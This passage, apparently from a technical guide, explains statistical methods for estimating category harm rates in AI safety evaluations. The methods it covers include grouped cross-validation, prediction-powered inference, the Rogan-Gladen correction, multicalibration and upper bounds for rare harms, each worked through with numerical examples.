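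The state comparison also has a weakness, because the published state rates come from the same survey as the training data and so are not independent labels. This favours models that can learn each state's average, which helps explain why the state-only model has the lowest error. Ahlquist and Thai did not choose that model because it gives every district in a state the same rate. It is also wrong by 5.2 points in the private-sector column, since it cannot distinguish private-sector workers from public-sector ones. A predictor could likewise give the right rate for fraud as a whole but the wrong rates for investment scams and identity theft.

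The researchers then tested the chosen model on counties with enough survey data for a direct estimate, which gave 192 comparisons over four years. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.80, but only 40% of the model's estimates fell within the survey's 95% intervals, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model were exact and the intervals accurate. The model also understated the differences between counties. Its county estimates differed from their state's rate by 1.4 points on average, compared with 3.7 points for the survey's, although sampling noise accounts for some of the 3.7. Harm evaluators could run a similar check on the subcategories that have the most labels.

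### How to split the labelled items

Many safety test sets contain groups of related items. Evaluators insert different harmful requests into the same attack template, a fixed piece of text designed to make a model comply. They also reword the same request in several ways. If an analyst fits a predictor to nine versions of a prompt and tests it on the tenth, the test will be too easy.

The right split depends on what the predictor will be used for. Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, use the example of predicting students' grades. Leaving out one student at a time tests predictions for a new student in a class that is already in the training data. To test predictions for a student in a new class, the analyst must leave out the whole class. Liu and Rue recommend stating the prediction task explicitly and then choosing the groups to match it.

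Survey statisticians have developed rules for data that combine groups of this kind with fixed categories. In March 2026, Mitchell described design-based cross-validation, a method from work by Iparragirre and colleagues, in *Survey Statistics*. The method keeps each sampling unit, which may be a cluster of people such as a school, within a single fold. It rejects any split that puts an entire stratum, such as a state, into one fold. It also adjusts the weights so that each part of the data represents the original sample. In April, Mitchell discussed the method again in *Survey Statistics*, this time for assessing MRP models.

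These rules carry over to safety evaluation if prompts or attack templates are the sampling units and harm categories are the strata. This application is an inference from survey practice. For a predictor that will face new prompts in known categories, the evaluator should

- put all the variants of a prompt, or all the items from one attack template, in the same fold
- make sure that every category still has labelled items in the training data for each fold
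- reweight the remaining items so that each category keeps its intended share.

For instance, if weapons assistance has 50 labels and 10 of them are in the test fold, each of the other 40 should count 1.25 times in training. Some items may belong both to a family of reworded prompts and to an attack template. The evaluator then has to decide whether the families or the templates will be new when the predictor is in use, and keep each of those groups in a single fold. If both will be new, any items linked by a family or a template should stay in the same fold.

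A ready-made judge needs no training folds, but related items still affect the noise calculation. Suppose 300 labels come from 30 templates with 10 items each, and labels within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the labelled rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as t(1 − t)/n, so the 300 labels give about the same precision as 81 independent ones. The correction m(1 − m)/(n − 1) would be far too small. If the templates are equal in size and the evaluator sampled them at random, a better correction is the sample variance of the 30 templates' harm rates, divided by 30.

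Holding out whole categories is appropriate only if the predictor will have to estimate rates for new categories without any labels. Otherwise it measures the wrong kind of error, because it withholds the labels that a fitted model would use in practice to learn how the categories differ. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, make the same distinction between a new observation in a known group and a new group. They also found that common shortcuts to avoid refitting the model for each group often gave unreliable results. With only a handful of harm categories, refitting each time is usually practical. The small number of categories is a bigger problem, because four categories provide only four tests of how the predictor handles a new one, however many items each contains.

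## Correcting category rates with human labels

An evaluator can use a random audit sample to estimate a predictor's average error in a category, then subtract it from the predicted rate. The corrected rate is often more accurate than the predicted rate or the rate among the labelled items.

### Adding back the average error

The simplest correction is

corrected rate = average score of all items + average of (label − score) in the audit sample.

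Suppose people label 300 of the 1,500 self-harm responses and find 7 harmful ones. Predictor P's average score over all 1,500 is 4.34%, more than double the true rate of 2%. On the 300 labeled responses, P's scores average 4.56% and the labels average 2.33%, so the scores are 2.23 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting this difference from 4.34% gives a corrected rate of 2.11%.

The labels alone would have given an estimate of 2.33%, because the sample happened to contain one more harmful response than expected. That response also raised P's average score in the sample, so most of the sampling error cancelled in the corrected estimate.

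Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is unbiased at any sample size, however poor the predictor is. The evaluator must draw the audit sample at random and must not have used its labels to build the predictor. If some items were more likely to be selected than others, the evaluator has to weight each audited item's error by one over the item's chance of selection.

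The quality of the predictor determines how precise the corrected rate is. With n audited items and a large supply of scored ones, the two standard errors are

labels alone: √(t(1 − t) / n)

corrected rate: √(Var(y − f) / n).

For self-harm advice and 300 labels, these are 0.81 and 0.27 percentage points. An evaluator using labels alone would need about 2,750 to match the precision of the corrected rate. Item-level accuracy helps here because P separates harmful from harmless responses well, which makes Var(y − f) small, and the correction removes the bias that made P's own rate wrong. Predictor Q gives every response the same score, so correcting it returns the labelled rate.

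The standard errors depend on which rate the evaluator wants. They fall to 0.72 and 0.24 points for the rate among only these 1,500 responses, because a fifth of the responses already have labels. If the 1,500 are a sample from a larger population and the evaluator wants that population's rate, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.43 points. Labelling all 1,500 would only reduce it to 0.36 points.

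### Tuning the correction

PPI can also make an estimate less precise. In weapons assistance, where 1% of responses are harmful, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity wrongly flags about 4% of responses, so its errors vary more than the labels do. With 300 labeled responses drawn from a large pool, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points from the labels alone and 1.14 points with PPI.

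PPI++, a tuned version, avoids this by controlling how much the predictor counts:

corrected rate = average label in the audit sample + λ × (average score of all items − average score in the audit sample).

Setting λ to 0 gives the labelled rate, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. (Chen and colleagues average the scores over the items without labels, which makes little difference when the audit sample is a small part of the total.) When scored items are plentiful, the best λ is Cov(y, f) / Var(f). The variance is then 1 − ρ² times the variance from labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. For the weapons judge, the best λ is 0.18 and the standard error is 0.53 points, slightly lower than with labels alone.

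In practice the evaluator estimates λ from the audit sample, which adds some error, especially when the sample contains few harmful items. P is an unrealistic case because its scores perfectly separate the two kinds of response. Its best λ of 1.49 would convert its scores exactly into labels and leave no error.

PPI++ relies on a straight-line relationship between scores and labels. Chen and colleagues also study a more flexible version, in which the evaluator estimates the share of harmful items at each score, averages those shares over all items and adds the average remaining error. With yes-or-no flags, the two methods are equivalent in large samples because a line can always pass through two points. In their simulation with three-level ratings and a continuous outcome, the flexible version gave narrower intervals when the relationship was curved.

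### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Another approach starts from the predictor's sensitivity and specificity. The first section's formula for the expected flag rate, with the terms in the true rate t collected, is

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity),

and solving for t gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

t = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

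Suppose the same judge evaluates the 3,000 fraud responses, of which 150 are harmful. It flags 135 of the harmful responses and 114 of the 2,850 harmless ones, for a total of 249, or 8.3% of the responses. The corrected rate is (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.043 / 0.86 = 5%, which is the true rate.

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from audited items, and errors in those estimates carry over to the rate:

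| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 96% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 97% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 91% | −0.9% |

When 5% of responses are harmful, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate more than a ten-point error in sensitivity, because the other 95% are harmless. At a true harm rate of t, a small error in specificity matters (1 − t) / t times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or 19 times when t is 5%. The corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, which happens often with rare harms.

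The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by five. If they add up to 100%, the judge flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate and the formula divides by zero.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that covers both the sampling of items and the uncertainty in the two error rates. It uses the variance

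[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where p is the flag rate among n items, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items with human labels. They also add one success and one failure to each set of human-labelled counts, which helps when the counts are small. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, these 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw flag rate almost never did, except at a few true rates.

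The variance formula also shows how to divide the calibration set between harmful and harmless items. For the fraud judge, an equal split wastes labels. With 300 labels and a large supply of flagged items, it gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The allocation rule that Lee and colleagues propose would use about seven harmless items for every harmful one and reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. A random sample of 300, with about 15 harmful items, gives the same standard error as their rule.

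### Comparing the two approaches

The large-sample formulas from Chen and colleagues give these standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Each category has 300 random labels and a large supply of flagged items.

| Category | True rate | Labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10% | 1.73 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
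| Fraud | 5% | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| Self-harm advice | 2% | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Weapons assistance | 1% | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 1.32 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than labels alone in every category except harassment. The last row is only approximate, since 300 labels would include about three harmful responses. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that no standard method can improve on PPI++ when the outputs are flags.

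Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen has a lower variance than labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, it never helps unless both exceed about 85%. At 90%, it helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%. By the same formula, a category with a true rate of 2% would require a judge with sensitivity and specificity of about 98%. JADES, the most accurate of the three jailbreak evaluators whose counts could be recovered from Mu's comparison, had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96%.

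Rogan-Gladen can still work when the audit sample comes from a different source than the items being evaluated. It assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, but allows the harm rates to differ. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, which is usually false when the harm rates differ. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that fixed the true rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

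Suppose an evaluator audited fraud responses from an older version of the tested system, where 10% were harmful, and uses those labels to correct the estimated rate for a new version, where the true rate is 5%. The table gives the expected estimates if the judge's error rates stay the same, and if its sensitivity falls to 70% because the new version's harmful responses are subtler.

| Method | Same error rates | Sensitivity falls to 70% |
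|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PPI | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| PPI++ | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0% | 3.8% |

PPI++ is the most precise method when the audit sample is representative, but here it gives too much weight to the old labels. Rogan-Gladen is exact in the middle column and understates the rate by about a quarter in the last one. PPI comes closest in the last column only because two errors happen to offset each other. A fresh random audit of the new version would avoid the problem. (Evaluators who compare several systems with one set of labels face the same issue, which a later section covers.)

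### Tests with language-model judges

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. Human labels covered 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only 1% of items labelled, Rogan-Gladen estimates were also considerably biased.

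They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each pair of models had between 414 and 494 comparisons, and the researchers treated the human votes on a random 10% as the audit sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

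| Method | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++, flexible version and maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |

In some cases, none of the intervals from the uncorrected judge contained the true win rate. But the judges were so weak that even the best corrections may have gained nothing from using them. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide.

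Lee and colleagues got much better results from Rogan-Gladen on older Chatbot Arena data. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen 95% intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and such large differences in quality are probably easier to judge. But none of the seven judges they tested on this benchmark was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to have a lower variance than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

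Both studies estimate how often people prefer one answer to another, and those rates are much closer to 50% than most harm rates are. The same formulas work for harm labels, but the intervals will have different widths. When the true rate is 2%, false alarms can easily outnumber harmful responses, so specificity matters more than it did in these tests.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) aims to get more from small audit samples by ruling out implausible error rates. Its method uses maximum likelihood to choose the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed counts most probable. The six counts are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items in three groups: audited harmful items, audited harmless items, and items without human labels. Without restrictions on the error rates,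 the estimate has the same large-sample variance as PPI++.

Shen and colleagues then limit sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to 75% credible intervals estimated from the audit sample. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Suppose a fraud audit finds 15 harmful responses, 13 of them flagged, and 285 harmless ones, 11 of them flagged. The method would limit sensitivity to about 72–92% and the false-alarm rate to about 3–5.5%, and more labels would narrow these ranges.

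Their theory covers the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes the two error rates at single values. For the fraud judge, with 300 audited responses out of 3,000, it gives these standard errors for the rate in the population that the responses represent:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.26 |
| Maximum likelihood, error rates unrestricted | 0.96 |
| Maximum likelihood, error rates known exactly | 0.55 |

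Knowing the error rates would help, but assuming a wrong value creates a bias that more data cannot remove. If the evaluator assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% when it was really 4%, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too low, and the typical error would be about 1.05 points, which is worse than with no restriction. Using ranges instead of single values reduces this risk. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover ranges estimated from the same labels as the rate itself.

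One test of the restricted method is close to a harm evaluation. It used human safety labels from SafeRLHF, with LLaMA-3.3-70B as the judge, to estimate how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe responses. The restricted method reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Another version grouped the responses by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group. When labels were scarce, it reduced mean squared error by more than 30%, equivalent to having over 40% more labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, the reductions were up to 9% for the first version and 23% for the second. These tests estimated one overall rate, so they do not show how well the method would work for separate harm categories.

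### Error rates that differ between categories

Correcting every category with the same sensitivity and specificity can make category rates less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. Evaluators with few labels may want to do this so they can estimate both values from all the categories combined. Suppose a judge has different weaknesses in the four categories of the invented evaluation. For example, it often flags supportive, harmless replies about self-harm, and it misses more fraud than harassment.

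| Category | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 450 of 500 | 180 of 4,500 | 12.6% |
| Fraud | 120 of 150 | 57 of 2,850 | 5.9% |
| Self-harm advice | 24 of 30 | 147 of 1,470 | 11.4% |
| Weapons assistance | 3 of 5 | 5 of 495 | 1.6% |
| All categories | 597 of 685 | 389 of 9,315 | 9.86% |

The pooled sensitivity is 87.2% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 4.2%. The next table shows the Rogan-Gladen estimate for every category using those two numbers. It also shows PPI estimates with a pooled correction, which subtracts the judge's average error over all categories, 3.01 points, from each category's flag rate.

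| Category | True rate | Flag rate | Pooled Rogan-Gladen | Pooled PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10% | 12.6% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Fraud | 5% | 5.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Self-harm advice | 2% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Weapons assistance | 1% | 1.6% | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| All categories | 6.85% | 9.86% | 6.85% | 6.85% |

Both corrections give exactly the right overall rate, but the fraud estimate is less accurate than the uncorrected flag rate, and the self-harm estimate is more than four times the true rate. Checking only the total would not reveal these errors. Using each category's own error rates would give all four true rates exactly.

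In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment. One language model solved each problem alone and then again after seeing another model's solution. Reitich measured how often seeing the other solution corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. These two rates could differ across the problems' five levels of difficulty. Reitich estimated them from two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third set, given the first model's accuracy alone.

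| Problems in the third set | Error with pooled rates | Error with separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of five levels | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| One level at a time, average | 7.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Worst level, averaged over test sets | 14.1 points | 9.9 points |

Pooled rates worked for the equal mix partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. They failed when the target was a single level, and an evaluator who publishes a rate for one harm category is in the same situation. The experiment measured changes in answers and used no judge to label them, so it supports the point about judges only by analogy.

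Separate rates are useful only if the groups differ and have enough labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Reitich found little detectable difference between questions grouped by length. In the invented evaluation, suppose the evaluator divides 300 labels equally among the four categories. PPI for fraud alone, with 75 labels, has a standard error of 2.0 points. Pooled PPI, with 300 labels spread over all responses, has a standard error of about 1.3 points but a bias of 2.1 points, so its typical error is about 2.5 points.

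For self-harm advice, the judge makes so many false alarms that 75 labels alone (1.6 points) give a better estimate than category-specific PPI (3.5 points). An evaluator using PPI++ would choose a small λ and rely mostly on the labels. Estimating the judge's sensitivity in this category would be harder, because 75 labels would include only one or two harmful responses. If a category has too few labels to estimate its own error rates, partial pooling can combine them with information from other categories.

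### Calibration across overlapping groups

When the predictor gives scores, the evaluator can also calibrate them within each category. One way is to group the audited items into bins by score and replace every score in a bin with the fraction of its audited items that are harmful. The average of the new scores estimates the category rate. With few labels, adding a single constant to every log-odds value in the category is safer. The constant is chosen so that the average score in the audit sample equals the average label.

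Evaluators may also want accurate rates for groups that cut across the categories, such as role-play prompts or prompts in a particular language. *Multicalibration* requires the scores to be calibrated in every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard algorithm for this. For harm scores it works as follows:

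1. Round the scores to a limited set of values, and list the groups.
2. For each combination of a group and a score v, find u, the share of its labelled items that is harmful.
3. Multiply (v − u)² by the combination's share of all labelled items.
4. Take the combination with the largest result and change its scores from v to u.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the calibration error in every group is within a set tolerance.

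Each change lowers the item-level squared error by exactly the amount calculated in step 3. The second section splits squared loss into the variation of labels around u and (v − u)², and each change removes only the (v − u)² term.

Suppose 1,000 labelled responses all have a score of 0.10. They fall into two categories, fraud and harassment, and some of the prompts in each use role-play:

| | Responses | Harmful | Rate |
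|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role-play | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Fraud, other prompts | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Harassment, role-play | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Harassment, other prompts | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Both category rates are 10%, so the scores are already calibrated within each category. But 21% of the role-play responses are harmful. If the listed groups are fraud, harassment and role-play, the algorithm makes these changes:

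| Change | Group | Score | Fall in squared error | Fraud estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.00484 | 13.7% |
| 2 | Fraud | 0.10 to 0.03 | 0.00196 | 9.0% |
| 3 | Harassment | 0.10 to 0.02 | 0.00128 | 9.0% |
| 4 | Fraud | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.00018 | 10.0% |
| 5 | Harassment | 0.21 to 0.18 | 0.00018 | 10.0% |

The first change improves the role-play estimate but makes the fraud estimate wrong, so the algorithm has to keep checking every group. The last two changes are equally large, so either could come first. An evaluator who wants only this set's two category rates gains nothing from the process, because those rates were already correct. The process helps if the mix of prompts changes. If two thirds of fraud prompts used role-play instead of one third, the fraud rate would rise to 17%, which the new scores would correctly give, while the original scores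 would still give 10%.

The tolerance in step 5 is looser for small groups. Fedorova and colleagues measure a group's calibration error as the average squared gap between its scores and harmful shares, and they allow this error to be as large as α divided by the group's share of all items. The error in a group's rate is at most the square root of its calibration error. With α = 0.0001, the harassment rate in the invented evaluation could be off by up to 1.4 percentage points and the weapons rate by up to 4.5. An evaluator who wants the weapons rate within one point needs an α of 0.000005. These limits apply only to the labelled data, and the rates for new items can be further off because the algorithm may fit chance patterns in small groups.

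Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on predictions of whether Qwen3-8B, a language model, had answered questions correctly. They used topics as groups and added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Another language model sorted the responses into these groups. The table gives the average squared error on held-out responses from four sets of questions:

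| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All responses together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning group | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning group | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced item-level error by 4.5% to 15%. Calibration within topics did not consistently improve, staying about the same on average and in the worst topic. If harm categories behave like topics, calibrating by category should be enough for category rates. The reasoning groups could still reduce the number of human labels needed, since lower item-level error usually makes a PPI estimate more precise. They also reduced item-level error when predicting unsafe responses.

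### Errors hidden inside a group

Scores that are calibrated for a group can still be miscalibrated for smaller groups within it. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated scores by topic, and among the computer-security responses scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The two groups appear to contain only 34 and 53 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

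Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much of this variation a score hides. The analyst takes items with similar scores, divides them into regions by their other features, and compares the share of positives between regions. If items with a score of 0.7 split into one region with 60% positives and another with 80%, the score hides that difference. After corrections for binning and small samples, the result is a lower bound, because the share of positives may also vary within each region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found such hidden variation in image and language models, especially when the data differed from the training data.

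An evaluator can search for the groups where errors occur instead of listing groups in advance. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, train a random forest to predict the outcome on one part of the data. They group items into "pockets" when many of the forest's trees sort them together. On a separate part of the data, they measure the average prediction error in each pocket, with confidence intervals that allow for testing many pockets at once. A second set of pockets, based on a linear model, catches errors that follow one strong predictor.

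The method was applied to public synthetic data based on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm's score, converted into a predicted number of chronic conditions, had no detectable overall error, with an average prediction of 1.35 conditions and an average outcome of 1.36. But the score was wrong in all five forest pockets. It was 0.78 conditions too low in the pocket with the sickest third of the records and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the other four.

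In simulations with errors planted in a known region, the combined method located the smaller errors better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. When the planted error was unrelated to the outcome, it did worse than a method that learned directly from the model's errors. Modenesi and colleagues also warn that opposite errors can still cancel out within a pocket.

These audits need a lot of labelled data. For yes-or-no outcomes, Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if it has at least 100 audited items, with at least 10 expected positives and 10 expected negatives. If the scores are roughly right, a pocket with a 2% harm rate would need about 500 labels, and one with a 1% rate about 1,000. The 500 weapons responses in the invented evaluation are too few to test even one pocket. A pocket that doesn't meet these minimums is untested, so it may still contain error.

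The ratio of observed to expected events, described earlier, is a much simpler check that can be used for every category. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, part of a software library for multicalibration, calculates the inverse, with the sum of the scores as the numerator. Either version can reveal a wrong average in a category, but not errors that cancel out within it.

### Which correction to use

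In most evaluations the best choice is a fresh random audit in each category, combined with PPI++. The other methods suit more specific situations:

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample from the category, and a useful predictor | PPI++ | λ is uncertain if the sample has few harmful items |
| The predictor barely separates harmful from harmless items | Labels alone | Wide intervals |
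| Scores have a curved relationship with the chance of harm | Calibration within the category, plus the average remaining error | The fitted curve may follow chance patterns |
| The audit sample has a different harm rate, but the judge's error rates are the same | Rogan-Gladen, with error rates for that category | Unstable if the judge is weak or harm is rare |
| Very few labels, and a small bias is acceptable | Maximum likelihood with limits on the error rates | Limits that are wrong cause a lasting bias |
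| The evaluator needs rates for overlapping groups, or the mix of prompts will change | Multicalibration, checked on new labels | Errors in groups that are not on the list |
| Labels cover all categories together, with few in each | Correct only the overall rate, or use partial pooling for category rates | Pooled error rates can make category rates worse |

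## Estimating rates for rare harms

All the corrections in the previous section depend on finding some harmful items, and a rare category has few of them. Weapons assistance is the hardest case in the invented evaluation. Only 5 of its 500 responses are harmful, a true rate of 1%.

### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Its expected flag rate in this category is

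0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 0.90% + 1.98% = 2.88%.

The judge flags about 14 of 500 responses, and roughly 10 of those flags are false alarms. The flag rate is nearly three times the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 98% of responses correctly. Its specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

Wrong flags can also outnumber correct ones at less extreme rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, considers a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when 8% of user queries are malicious. Out of 100 queries, the detector would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 9.

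The Rogan-Gladen correction would turn the 2.88% back into 1% if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly. But suppose the evaluator estimated specificity from 500 harmless items. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500), or 0.63 percentage points, and it carries over to the corrected rate as

0.63 × (1 − t) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.63 × 0.99 / 0.88 = 0.70 points.

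This error alone is nearly as large as the rate. The number of mistakes the judge makes on these 500 responses also varies by chance, which adds an error of about 0.7 points. Together, the two errors give a standard error of 1.0 points on a rate of 1%. Reducing the error from specificity to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 harmless items.

Epidemiologists had this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a study in Santa Clara county, California, tested people for antibodies. About 1.5% of the tests were positive. The test's estimated false positive rate was about 0.5%, based on only two false positives. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the true rate had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also concluded that the data alone could not rule out a rate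 of 0%. It calculated that lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point would raise the estimated infection rate by about 1.3 percentage points.

Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable in this situation. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) warned in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* that intervals from large-sample formulas and the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, may contain the true rate less often than they should. They developed an exact method and used it to reanalyse the Santa Clara data.

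In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The company cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. These figures describe what users write, not harm by the model, but false alarms affect both kinds of estimate in the same way.

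### When the sample contains no harmful items

An evaluator can avoid the judge's errors by relying on human labels, but a small sample may then contain no harm at all. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that 100 random labels include no harmful item is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. (If the evaluator draws them from the 500 weapons responses without replacement, it is 33%.)

The labelled rate m in such a sample is 0%, so the usual standard error, √(m(1 − m)/n), is also zero. An evaluator who used it would report a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against this mistake to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero. It also cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals or a shortcut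 called the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of an empty sample. Setting

(1 − t)ⁿ = 0.05

gives t = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, this is close to 3/n. An evaluator who finds nothing in 100 labels can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.7/n.)

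The next table shows the bound for several sample sizes, and the chance of getting an empty sample at three true rates.

| Labels, none harmful | Upper bound | Chance if true rate is 1% | Chance if 0.5% | Chance if 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 37% |

An evaluator who wants to show that a rate is below 1% needs 300 labels, none of them harmful. If the true rate is 0.5%, the attempt will fail 78% of the time, even though the claim is true. Planning for a sample with no harmful items makes sense only if the true rate is probably far below 1%. Otherwise the evaluator needs a larger sample, which can contain a few harmful items and still give an upper bound below 1%.

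The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator drew the items at random from the category and fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who discards a sample with a harmful item and draws another cannot use the rule.
- The items are independent. In an earlier example, 300 labels from 30 attack templates gave about as much information as 81 independent ones, so the bound would be about 3.7% instead of 1%.
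- The labellers recognize every harmful item they see. If they recognize only 60%, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n.
- The prompts represent the use that the claim is about. A bound from a benchmark does not cover kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out.

When the category is small, the evaluator can use an exact calculation for sampling without replacement. If the evaluator samples 100 of the 500 weapons responses and finds none harmful, up to 13 of the 500 could still plausibly be harmful. The upper bound is therefore 2.6%, slightly lower than 3%.

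### When the judge flags nothing

A judge that flags no items is much weaker evidence that a harm is rare than a human sample with no harmful items, since the judge may be unable to flag the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and compares the automatic pass-or-fail verdicts of its built-in judge with a thorough human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the verdicts caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they caught none of the 23 separate defects that people confirmed. A running estimate over all batches put the share caught at about 18%.

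The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot repair an estimate from a judge that never flags anything, because the corrected rate will not be above zero. If the flag rate were 10%, sensitivities of 18% to 22% and specificities of 95% to 100% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues offer this range only as an illustration, because they had not measured specificity and their sensitivity figures are for recurring problems rather than single conversations.

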